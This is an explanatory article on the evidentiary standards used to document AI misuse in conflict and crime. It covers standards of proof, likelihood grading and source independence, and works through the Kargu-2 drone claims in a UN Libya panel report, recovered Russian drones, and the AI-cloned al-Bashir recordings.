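# Evidentiary standards for documenting AI misuse in conflict and crime

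## What a claim of AI misuse asserts and how proof is graded

AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm or help cause it. Journalists, police forces, technology companies and United Nations bodies regularly report cases in war and ordinary crime. Their evidence may be a recovered weapon, a company's account logs, or a single remark from a person they cannot name. Evidentiary standards are the rules investigators use to decide whether such evidence justifies stating a claim as fact or only as a suspicion.

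Nobody has yet agreed on evidentiary standards for AI. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists them among the gaps in AI forensics, the young field that investigates AI systems after an incident. People who document AI misuse therefore borrow standards from older fields, chiefly human rights inquiry, criminal law and intelligence analysis.

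### Five claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "an AI drone killed soldiers". Headlines close to it followed a UN panel's 2021 report on Libya, Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* among them, although the panel, as Connecticut Public (2021) noted, had not said explicitly that the autonomous weapons killed anyone. The sentence reads like one fact. It makes four claims, and a fifth as soon as somebody adds whose drone it was:

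1. Event: a drone attacked soldiers at a certain place and time.
2. AI involvement: someone used an AI system at all in that attack.
3. AI contribution: without the AI system, the harm would probably not have happened in the same way.
4. Attribution: a particular person, group or state was responsible.
5. Extent: the harm was as stated, so the victims really were soldiers and they really died.

Evidence for one of these may not support the others. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone came down near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and three civilians died. Those facts address the event and its extent. The evidence of AI involvement is unusually good. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer, in the wreckage, along with unencrypted object-recognition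 software.

Showing that AI contributed to the deaths requires separate evidence. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone hit a wall while trying to reach the petrol station, and its debris killed the three. A human pilot with the same target might have hit the same wall. An investigator would have to show that the software picked the target, or flew the last stretch, in a way that a pilot would not have. Early accounts seldom show this, and official reporting rules allow for that. Under the European Commission's approach, as described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a company reporting an incident at first gives only a likely cause and can leave the definitive one for a final report.

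The computer is also weak evidence for attribution. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that it is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets, so its presence does not identify the buyer. Attributing the drone to Russia requires other evidence, such as the airframe, a type called Molniya that Russian forces fly. The sources also differ on what the AI did. Ruberry's headline calls the drone "fully autonomous". Tu.no reports a narrower Ukrainian claim, that Russia lets AI choose the final target, and the officials and experts cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) described human operators who had directed the aircraft.

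Human rights investigators already separate questions in this way. In its guidance for commissions of inquiry, the United Nations human rights office has analysts ask first whether the events took place, then whether they broke the law, and finally who was responsible. The evidence for each question tends to come from different sources. In *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions*, Peake warns that investigators are unlikely to have a video showing the whole chain of events and the perpetrator's role in it.

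Suppose an investigator gives each of the five claims a probability of 80 per cent, given that the ones before it hold. The probability that the whole sentence is true is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the sentence is probably false even though each claim looks fairly solid. However strong the other claims are, the whole sentence can never be more probable than the weakest one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) similarly ties the confidence of a classification to its most uncertain contributing factor.

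### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how sure an investigator must be before stating something as a finding. Four standards are in common use, ranked by how much certainty they require. Most of the examples below come from the UN guidance. The criminal standard is in Article 66 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court.

| Standard | What it asks for | Who has used it | Purpose |
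|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to suspect | Reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, that tends to show the thing happened or the person took part | UN inquiries on Darfur (2004), Timor-Leste (2006) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2008) | Identifying suspects, listing incidents |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | A reliable body of information from which an ordinarily prudent person would have reason to believe it | UN commissions on Syria (2011–2014) and North Korea (2013) | Publishing findings of fact |
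| Balance of probabilities | More likely true than not | UN missions on the Gaza flotilla (2010) and Libya (2011); civil courts in many countries | Findings of fact, disputes between parties |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt left in the judges' minds | The International Criminal Court and other criminal courts | Convicting a person |

UN commissions do not use the highest standard of proof because they do not have to establish guilt as a court does. They have mostly used the two lowest standards. According to the guidance, the choice may depend on what information a commission can obtain, so two commissions may both report "findings" and mean different things by the word. The guidance says a commission should therefore name and explain its standard in the report.

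The labels are still rough. Only the balance of probabilities corresponds to an obvious number, anything above 50 per cent. The guidance lists the flotilla mission under that standard, but the mission's members wrote that they had to feel "sure of their conclusions", which seems to require a probability well above 50 per cent.

Sanctions panels, which are groups of independent experts who report to a UN Security Council committee on breaches of sanctions, have even looser standards. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, finds that these panels have no systematic, codified rules and use ad hoc methods, including for evidentiary standards. She also lists a potential lack of due process among their problems. Due process includes the right of reply, the chance for those accused to see and answer the evidence before or after publication. This right is a separate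 safeguard from the standard of proof, so a panel could satisfy one without the other.

A low standard of proof is defensible when the purpose is to prompt further inquiry, as long as readers know which standard was used. A headline misleads them if it shortens "there are reasonable grounds to believe that a drone attacked" to "a drone attacked".

### Likelihood and confidence

A standard of proof is a threshold that the evidence either meets or doesn't. Intelligence analysts advise people who will have to act whether or not the evidence meets it, so they grade claims by likelihood and confidence instead. Likelihood is the probability that the claim is true, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is.

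The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the scheme in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which binds the American intelligence agencies. Likelihood has seven bands:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

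Confidence has no such scale. It may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the subject. An earlier 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels without defining them, and the US National Intelligence University (NIU) attributes the agencies' inconsistent use of the term to that omission.

Two claims can be equally likely but held with different levels of confidence. Anyone will put the chance of a coin landing heads at 50 per cent, with high confidence, because nothing they could plausibly learn about the coin would change the figure much. An analyst holding one anonymous message that a gang used a chatbot to write its ransom notes may also settle on 50 per cent, but with far lower confidence, because the next phone call could shift the figure to 10 or to 90.

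Readers easily confuse "high confidence" with "highly likely", so ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst following this rule might write, "The attackers probably used a language model. Our confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one company's account."

ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, which may be the more useful rule for AI cases. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the module's presence in the wreckage is information, while the claim that the software chose the target is a judgement. That judgement assumes the target-selection function was running on that flight. Under the ODNI rules, an analyst would have to state this assumption and explain how the judgement would be affected if it were wrong.

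### Independent sources and copies

A primary source, such as an eyewitness, a piece of wreckage or a server log, is in direct contact with the event. A secondary source passes on information from a primary source. The UN guidance tells interviewers to ask witnesses how they know what they describe, because a person may tell a neighbour's story as vividly as their own.

Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that does not depend on the first one. Under the guidance, investigators should seek it whatever the standard of proof. They should aim for two further independent and reliable sources, though one may be enough if the original is a reliable primary source. The investigator's own observation can count as corroboration. If no second source exists, as often happens with torture, investigators may instead check the account against what they know of the place, the alleged perpetrators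 and similar incidents.

Corroboration depends on whether reports are independent, not on how many there are. The Insider, Tu.no and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) all covered the Zaporizhzhia strike, but they credit the same article in The New York Times, so they count as one report. That article relies on Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. Because Ukraine is a party to the war, a second newspaper that interviewed the same people would be only partly independent of the first.

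A small calculation shows how much this matters. Say an investigator starts by giving a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, which in odds is 1 to 4. Then a report arrives, of a kind that is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has the investigator multiply the odds by that factor, known as the likelihood ratio:

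- Start: odds of 1 to 4, or 20 per cent.
- After the first report: 4 to 4, or 50 per cent.
- After a second, independent report of the same strength: 16 to 4, or 80 per cent.
- After a second report that merely copies the first: still 4 to 4, or 50 per cent.

A copied report adds no evidence for a claim. Once the first report exists, a copy is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

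Suppose that of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. If a first report appears for 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, 16 of each have a report. An independent second report with the same rates would appear for about 13 of the 16 true claims and about 3 of the 16 false ones, so about 13 of the 16 claims with both reports would be true. A second report that copies the first would appear for all 32 claims, and only half of those would be true, the same share as after the first report.

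Most second reports fall between full independence and mere repetition. If another journalist spoke to the same official but also saw a photograph, the ratio might be 2, and the probability of the claim would be 67 per cent. Treating retellings as independent reports quickly leads to large errors. At the ratios used here, counting the New York Times article and its three retellings as four independent reports would give 98 per cent, when the correct figure is 50.

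The likelihood ratio is also specific to a claim. A photograph of a crater may be excellent evidence that a strike took place but have a ratio of 1 for AI involvement, because a drone with a human pilot would leave the same crater.

People are not good at this kind of discounting. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion based on one primary source as in one based on several independent sources. This held even for participants who had just said independent agreement was more believable. But in two experiments with a mock social media feed, *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* found that participants weighed copied and independent claims about equally when they had seen only a few, and gave the independent ones more weight as the number grew. If that carries over to news, readers are most likely to give copied reports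 too much weight in the first hours of a story, when there are few reports and most have the same origin.

### Why AI is hard to document

All of this applies to any contested event, but AI adds further difficulties, the first being that the model leaves little trace. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that a weapon's autonomy lies mainly in its software. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and the two may differ only in a setting. A specialised AI chip in the wreckage does not prove that the drone was autonomous, because a drone may use one to process images while a person still picks the targets. Kallenborn considers missing components more informative, because a drone with no such chip very probably lacks autonomous capability, and a drone with no means of receiving remote commands very probably flew without them.

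Investigators often cannot examine a drone's software. Georgia Tech's *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* explains that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that a crash can wreck the onboard computer. Yizhi Huang, who leads the research, told Georgia Tech that the model is the part "no one can examine after a crash"; his team has built a tool to reconstruct what it was doing. The investigators were lucky that the code at Zaporizhzhia was readable, but code alone can show only what the drone was able to do, not what it did.

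Chatbots and other online systems leave no wreckage. Hackers may leave indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as a server address that other defenders can search for, but these usually identify the tool without showing whether a language model helped write it. Open-source investigation, which works from public material such as online video, satellite images and public records, can often establish an event and its extent, but it rarely uncovers the prompts someone used. The evidence that would settle whether AI was involved is in the user's own files or in provider records, meaning the prompts, outputs and account data that an AI company holds about its users.

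Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their scheme around this problem of access. The provider can examine the model and its training data. A business that deploys the model has logs and prompts. An outsider, such as a regulator, sees only inputs and outputs. In their invented example, an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and the final report gives each claim its own confidence level: high for the claim that someone had tampered with the training data, medium for the route through the firm's systems, and low for what outsiders had observed.

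The full text that a model received may be lost once the request ends unless someone logged it. The model and its training data last much longer, but usually only the provider has them, so the people first harmed are often the least able to get the evidence that would explain the harm.

Investigators keep ordinary digital evidence trustworthy by computing a hash, a short string that changes if the file changes, and by keeping a chain of custody, a record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. This works for a saved log but not for a live model, which the provider may update without notice. An outsider who tests the model a month later cannot show that it is the same version that caused the damage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact version that produced it, and treat it as a capability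 that investigators still lack.

Public databases cannot supply the missing evidence. Each entry, or incident record, summarises one harmful event involving AI and links to its sources, and its writer needs some causal test to decide what to include. But the databases depend on what people have published or volunteered. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they lack activity logs, system details, and information about the tools the system used.

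Companies use the term "AI" to sell products as well as to describe them. A manufacturer may apply it to anything from a simple tracking routine to a system that picks its own targets, and an army may welcome a reputation for having it. Watts and Bode found a similar problem with the word "autonomy" when they compiled *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, which covers drones that circle an area and then dive on a target. They call the notion contested and politicised, found the public information vague and sometimes contradictory, and could not tell whether armed forces had ever fielded the features listed. A brochure is therefore poor evidence of what happened in a given attack, although it is decent evidence of what a company wants buyers to believe. Investigators get further by first asking what the software did, such as whether it held a course, recognised a vehicle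 or selected one to hit, and deciding afterwards whether to call it AI.

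## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya: how a UN sanctions panel reports evidence

The headlines about an AI drone killing soldiers in Libya are based on a few lines in a 548-page report on an arms embargo. Majumdar Roy Choudhury, Aoun and colleagues (2021) described in *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* how the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, in the first half of 2020. One of the weapons in their account is the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. Its maker, the Turkish state-owned company STM, markets it as a weapon that an operator can fly by hand or leave to steer itself with image recognition.

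The report, signed by six experts, supports many of its claims with documents, photographs and witness accounts, but it includes almost no evidence that a reader could check for its most famous claim, the one about the Kargu-2.

### Sanctions panels and their rules

The Security Council often appoints a sanctions panel when it imposes an arms embargo or freezes assets. A panel cannot try anyone or compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. It mostly writes letters, often to the governments it suspects. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the Libya panel sent 91 letters to member states and received 55 replies. Turkey answered four of the eight letters it received, and Libya answered none of its ten. A panel also exists only as long as the Council keeps renewing it, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea.

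Panels worked for years without common rules. The Council set up a working group on sanctions in 2000, but according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions Implementation* (2007), its members failed to reach consensus for more than five years, largely because of the positions of various permanent members. In 2006 they finally agreed on a document, numbered S/2006/997, with methodological standards for expert groups. Under these standards a panel should:

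- identify its sources where it can, and treat confidential ones with care;
- rely on verified documents and on what its experts have seen for themselves;
- seek independent corroboration for anything it could not inspect;
- explain its method;
- let those it accuses reply, and publish their rebuttals;
- put the hard evidence in annexes.

The Libya panel summarised the aim as meeting "the highest achievable standard". This sets no threshold, because the highest standard achievable in a war zone may be quite low.

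Panels are not required to follow the 2006 standards. In *Resolution 1732 (2006)*, the UN Security Council took note of them "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to do the same. Kapoor's complaint that panels use ad hoc methods is therefore unsurprising, and some panel members seem to share it. According to the *Compendium* of a later High Level Review of UN sanctions, representatives of the expert groups wanted clear, public methods, including on evidence, and thought these would make governments feel safer sharing information. Some experts also raised differences in mandate and political circumstances between sanctions regimes, which make a single set of rules harder to write.

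Loose methods matter because a panel can harm people without convicting them. The Libya panel acknowledged that the "mere naming" of a person or company could have adverse effects, and as a rule it offered them a chance to reply. It allowed exceptions where a warning would let someone move assets, endanger a source or cut off the panel's access, or for any other reason it could show was reasonable.

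The panel's dealings with Azee Air, a cargo airline from Kazakhstan, show how the procedure works. The panel suspected the airline of flying military cargo from the United Arab Emirates to Libya, partly because its aircraft repeatedly disappeared from public flight-tracking sites. The airline's lawyer replied that pilots could not switch off parts of the tracking signal and that remote regions had too few ground stations to receive it. The panel took technical advice from Kazakhstan's aviation authority, had an independent source verify it, and published both the lawyer's argument and its reasons for rejecting it. By then Kazakhstan had suspended the airline's operating certificate for six months. The lawyer twice asked the panel for a "clearance letter" to the Kazakh authority, but the panel refused because it answers only to the Council's committee.

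### What the panel documented

The panel's case against the *Bana*, a Lebanese-flagged cargo ship, is much stronger than anything it published on autonomous drones. The ship left Mersin in Turkey on 24 January 2020, declaring Tunisia as its destination. Its tracking signal then stopped for more than two and a half days. A fuel delivery note shows it was in Tripoli on 29 January. Three crew members told Italian investigators in writing that ten Turkish soldiers had sailed with them and that the ship had unloaded military equipment in Tripoli. The crew's photographs show a howitzer and an anti-aircraft gun on board.

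| What a panel should supply | The *Bana*'s arms shipment | Autonomous attacks by the Kargu-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand witnesses | Written testimony from three crew members | None cited for the claim; "confidential military sources" for the account of the offensive as a whole |
| Documents | Fuel delivery note from Tripoli port | None cited for the claim |
| Observation or images | Photographs from on board, ship-tracking data | A one-page infographic on the weapon |
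| Independent corroboration | Testimony, tracking data and photographs agree | UN mission reporting, two think-tank papers and social media commentary, again for the whole account |
| Opportunity to reply | Letters to the home states of the ship's owner and operator | No reply appears in the account |

The panel gave better evidence that the Kargu-2 was present in Libya. Its table of embargo breaches lists a transfer of the drone, identified on 27 May 2020, with Turkey as the party responsible. Live Science reported that remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2. Wreckage is strong evidence of a breach, because the drone could hardly have reached Libya without one. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats the breach as certain but calls it "impossible to say" whether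 the attack crossed the threshold to autonomous warfare.

Naming Turkey as responsible requires more than identifying the manufacturer, because a weapon may change hands several times after it leaves the factory. The panel warned readers not to infer that the manufacturing country was to blame unless the table said so, and it left the "responsible" column empty for one Israeli-made weapon.

The panel's job also helps explain why the evidence is so lopsided. It had to establish who was sending weapons to Libya. Turkey would have breached the embargo by supplying the Kargu-2 whether or not the drone ever chose its own target, so autonomy made no difference to the finding the Council had asked for.

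### The lines about autonomy

Paragraph 63 of the report describes the Tripoli government's offensive, which its prime minister announced on 27 March 2020. Majumdar Roy Choudhury and colleagues wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or ...". Their examples were the Kargu-2 "and other loitering munitions", which circle before they dive. They added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator, which amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

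The unmanned combat aerial vehicles included the Bayraktar TB2, a larger armed drone that a crew flies from the ground. Because the sentence about the convoys uses "or", it would be true even if TB2s had carried out every attack and the Kargu-2 none.

The phrase "remotely engaged" is weak evidence either way about whether a human was at the controls. It could mean that someone was operating the drone remotely, but the panel also wrote of "remote air attacks" and "remote air technology" in the next two paragraphs, apparently meaning any attack from a distance.

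"Programmed to" is the hardest phrase to interpret. It could describe a function that STM built into every Kargu-2, or a setting that an operator chose on a particular day. A drone that doesn't require a data link may still have one. With an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, a person selects the target and the missile guides itself. "Find" implies that the Kargu-2 could select the target too, but a weapon may have a "capability" that nobody uses.

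The lines also give no date, place, unit, number of drones or victim, so they don't describe an identifiable event. News reports put the attack in March 2020, but that is when the offensive began, and the panel wrote only that the attacks came afterwards.

The Kargu-2's category is also unclear. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapons system in paragraph 63, but a loitering munition in its table and in the title of the annex. The table also lists the IAI Harpy, an Israeli weapon for which the panel named no supplier. The Harpy dates from the 1980s and dives on radar emissions without an operator's help. It is autonomous in a plain sense of the word, but it needs no machine learning. It may be one of the "other loitering munitions" the panel mentioned. If so, an autonomous weapon could have attacked Haftar's forces without any AI involvement.

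The sourcing is also thin. The sentence on autonomy has no source of its own and is covered only by a footnote to the heading of the six-paragraph account of the fighting. That footnote lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. In paragraph 63, the panel gave separate sources for the announcement of the offensive and for a claim about electronic jamming. It also wrote there that a Turkish drone called the Anka was "probably" in use, a judgement it elsewhere rated at more than 80 per cent based on images of wreckage, but it did not use "probably" in the sentence on autonomy.

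The panel may have known more than it published. It kept evidence in secure UN archives when disclosure would have put a source at risk, and one of its military sources may have prepared the drones for launch. The panel also listed an anti-drone gun among the equipment supplied to Haftar's side. Such guns usually jam a drone's radio link, so the Tripoli forces would have had a reason to use drones that could operate without one. That makes autonomous use somewhat more plausible, but a reader still cannot tell whether the panel based its sentence on an operator's account, an officer's guess or an STM brochure.

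The method annex leaves unclear how sure the panel was. In its rules for investigating violations of human rights and the laws of war, the panel wrote that it met its standard of proof when it had "reasonable grounds to believe" an account. The next sentence gives the standard as "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is far stricter. The same appendix describes the panel as "prevented from visiting Libya", but the main report records a visit in late November 2020. The panel appears not to have reconciled this text with the rest of the document.

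For an explosive attack on civilians, the panel required at least three kinds of evidence from a list of ten. The list includes two or more eyewitnesses, an independent investigation by an outside body, and technical evidence with images from at least two unrelated sources. After explosions killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June 2020, the panel obtained images showing that the area had come under heavy attack, but it declined to identify the weapon because the resolution was too low. These stricter rules did not cover the lines about the Kargu-2, because those lines concern fighters and appear in a background narrative on how embargo breaches had changed the war.

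To match the published evidence, the panel could have written that Turkey had supplied the Kargu-2, that its manufacturer advertised an autonomous mode, and that the panel had not established whether anyone used that mode in Libya.

### How the press turned this into a first killing

New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew attention to the lines in May 2021, about two months after the panel's report was published. Other outlets followed within days, and some altered the panel's words.

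Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* quoted the panel as writing that a Kargu-2 may have "hunted down and ... engaged" soldiers. The ellipsis replaces one word, "remotely". CNET's quotation, which Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* reproduces, goes further by omitting the unmanned combat aerial vehicles and the "or" without an ellipsis, so the panel appears to have named autonomous weapons as the only attackers. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* put "autonomous mode" in quotation marks as if quoting the panel, but the phrase does not appear in the panel's account of the offensive.

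The claim of deaths came from the next paragraph of the panel's report, which said that the two classes of drone together were defeating the Pantsir S-1, a mobile air-defence system, and that "these suffered significant casualties". Grammatically, "these" refers to the Pantsir systems, so the panel may have meant vehicles, crews or both. Live Science reported that Zachary Kallenborn, the drone researcher who wrote the Bulletin's article, interpreted this to mean that crew members had died and that autonomous weapons had contributed. In an article for The Verge, which Rešlová reprinted in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, James Vincent applied the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole. Under either reading, the passage does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 acting on its own.

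Several outlets were more careful in the body of a story than in its headline or opening. NPR's story, in the version WRVO published as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), announced the "wartime debut" of autonomous weapons, then noted that the panel had not explicitly reported any deaths. The web address of Connecticut Public's copy still contains an earlier headline about a first battlefield killing. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) attributed some of the casualties to the Kargu-2, then quoted Kallenborn: "We don’t know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". Al-Monitor wrote that the incident would be a debut for killer robots "if confirmed".

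The experts reporters consulted disagreed mainly about how much to read into the panel's phrasing. Kallenborn told The New York Times (*A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, 2021) that the report "heavily implies, but does not state" that a drone had harmed someone while acting autonomously. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations answered that the panel had not described how independently the drone acted, how much control people had over it or what effect it had. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but told The Verge, "we don’t necessarily know if it was".

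McDonald's reading is better. Kallenborn's inference holds only if "programmed to" describes what operators did in Libya, and the panel's words could just as well describe the product. McDonald also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were hitting the same retreating forces. It would therefore be difficult to link a particular death to a Kargu-2, even with proof that one had attacked autonomously.

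None of this coverage added evidence about the attack, because every story relied on the same few lines. The United Nations declined to comment to The New York Times, and STM did not respond. The AI Incident Database's *STM* page lists the case as an alleged remote use and dates it to 27 March 2020, the day the prime minister announced the offensive.

### The Turkish denials

STM and the Turkish government later rejected the claim. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkey could technically field such a capability but attacked only targets it had identified with complete certainty. He added that a human also controlled the flight to the target. According to The EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment.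 Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* also reported the company's denial.

The denials are weak evidence because Turkish officials would have denied autonomous attacks whether or not they had happened. Similarly, STM would have advertised autonomy even if nobody had used it. Demir's admission that the technology exists is perhaps slightly stronger evidence, although Turkey exports drones and so benefits from it too. UNIDIR treats contractors' claims about AI in roughly the same way as a hostile state's assurances that humans remain in control.

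The panel's own method gave officials more credit, accepting public statements made through official channels as factual unless it had established contrary facts. If Demir had issued his denial through such a channel before publication, the panel would have needed evidence of autonomous use to reject it. Asking STM and Turkey specifically about autonomy would therefore have helped test how much evidence the panel had.

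Eyewitnesses can testify to the place, time and casualties, but as UNIDIR notes, people on the ground could hardly have told whether the drones were still connected to an operator.

Whether the Kargu-2 counts as an autonomous weapon also depends on the definition. UNIDIR distinguishes between two kinds of drone, one that carries out every step of an attack and can tell different kinds of target apart, and one that only locks on to an object in its camera view and follows it. The second would resemble a heat-seeking missile, which armies have had for decades. UNIDIR suspects that the Kargu-2 fell somewhere in between, able to pick out people and vehicles in video but not to set priorities or weigh the legality of an attack. Investigators can still ask whether a person approved the target, whatever they call the weapon.

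An operator's approval of an attack may become harder to establish. STM (2026) reported that one operator had controlled 20 Kargus in a live-fire exercise on 20 May 2026, and that 15 countries now use the drone. An operator who can cancel one attack in its final seconds may not be able to check 20 at once.

### What a recovered drone can show

Physically examining a weapon can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the brochure or the denial. Ukrainian military intelligence, for example, took apart the V2U, a Russian attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reported the findings on 9 June 2025, when Russian forces were using the drone on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. The agency's main claim was that the V2U can use AI to search for and select targets by itself. It also published an inventory of the drone's parts,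 so outsiders can compare the claim with the hardware.

| Found in the V2U | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor | The drone could run image recognition on board | Whether software chose the target on a given flight |
| Only one satellite-navigation module | The designers probably expected jamming | How the drone actually navigates |
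| A mobile-network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card | A person could fly the drone from a distance | Whether anyone did |
| Identification data from two Russian and two Chinese companies | Who supplied and assembled parts | Who launched the drone |

In the passage quoted by Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*, the Ukrainian analysts wrote that the drone "likely" finds its way by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. They stated without qualification that it can select targets, although the presence of a processor and a camera does not prove this. Ukraine is also a party to the war and chose what to publish. Even so, the inventory is far more useful than the Libya panel's sentence, because anyone who recovers another V2U can check it.

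The V2U's modem complicates the claim of autonomy most. According to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, it lets a pilot fly the drone through its camera over the mobile network. The V2U therefore raises the same problem as the Kargu-2, since its hardware permits both autonomous and piloted attacks.

Autonomy is easier to infer from some drones. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a recovered Molniya with a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. By Kallenborn's reasoning about missing components, the lack of an antenna is better evidence of autonomy than the computer is. Investigators would first have to rule out that the antenna broke off or burned, for instance by looking for an empty connector or a severed cable. They would also have to consider whether somebody chose the target before launch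 and loaded its position or picture into the computer.

The best evidence would be in the drone's memory. The V2U has a solid-state drive, and an examiner who recovered one intact could copy it, compute a hash of the copy and work only from that. The examiner would look for three things:

1. Recognition software, and the kinds of object it can detect, which would show what the drone was able to select.
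2. The mission file, which would show whether somebody had loaded a specific target or only an area to search.
3. A flight log with the times at which the data link dropped, the software picked a target and the drone began its dive.

An investigator would have strong evidence of an autonomous attack if a log showed that the link had dropped before the software picked a target, and the mission file named only a search area. If the log's times also matched a video of the strike, the investigator could connect the log to particular victims. The operator's control unit might also help, because a recording of live video up to the moment of impact would show that the link was still working.

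The Kargu-2 is difficult to examine this way because it explodes when it works as intended. Investigators are most likely to find an intact memory in a drone that failed to explode or was captured. The Libya panel reached the country months after the offensive and published no examination of the drone's software. Even with an undamaged Kargu-2, the panel might have needed STM's help to read the data, and UNIDIR cautions that examining a weapon's internal parts won't always show what it can do.

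## Open-source investigation: the Berkeley Protocol and the fake Omar al-Bashir recordings

Readers could not check any evidence the Libya panel had of how the Kargu-2 behaved. Open-source investigators work from material that anyone can look up, so readers can repeat much of what they did. In October 2023 the BBC exposed a TikTok channel, The Voice of Sudan, that had been posting recordings made with an AI clone of former Sudanese president Omar al-Bashir's voice. The channel had presented them as leaks since late August, and according to The Decoder they had drawn hundreds of thousands of views during Sudan's civil war.

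The military overthrew Omar al-Bashir in 2019, and he faced accusations of war crimes. Nobody had seen him in public for a year, and people believed he was seriously ill. This made him convenient to imitate, because he was unlikely to appear on camera and deny making the recordings.

### Who wrote the Berkeley Protocol and why

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) contains the rules that best fit such a case. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, produced it with the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley's law school. OHCHR also wrote the guidance on standards of proof for commissions of inquiry. The Center began bringing lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists together to discuss open-source investigation in 2009, and work on the Protocol involved more than 150 consultations with experts. The two institutions present it as a successor to two UN manuals,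 one on investigating suspicious deaths and one on documenting torture.

War crimes investigators need such rules because they often have to rely on open-source material. They may start long after the events, a government may keep them out of the country, and most lack police powers. Phone videos and satellite images help them get around these obstacles, but before the Protocol, courts and human rights bodies used such material in what its foreword calls a "largely ad hoc manner". A court usually wants proof that an item is authentic and a record of who has handled it. An investigator who saved a video carelessly may be unable to provide either, even if the video is genuine.

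Under the Berkeley Protocol, information is open source if any member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorised access. A clip on TikTok qualifies, but a private reply from the person who runs the channel does not, because the Protocol treats anything learned by communicating with another user as closed. TikTok's own account data, the most likely place to find the name behind an anonymous channel, is also closed.

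The Berkeley Protocol recommends no particular software because tools change quickly. It was written with fakes in mind, though, and its cover shows a deepfake satellite image.

### From search to storage

The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Investigators may repeat this cycle many times, because they often return to searching after a discovery late in the process.

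Online inquiry means searching for new material and monitoring known sources. For The Voice of Sudan, an investigator would first write down a neutral question, such as who is speaking in the recordings and when they spoke, and then list what is known, assumed and missing. Al-Bashir's illness belongs among the assumptions, because an investigator who treats it as fact may decide too soon that the voice cannot be his. The searches need both Arabic and English keywords. The investigator should record the search terms that led to useful material, but the Protocol does not call for a record of every result.

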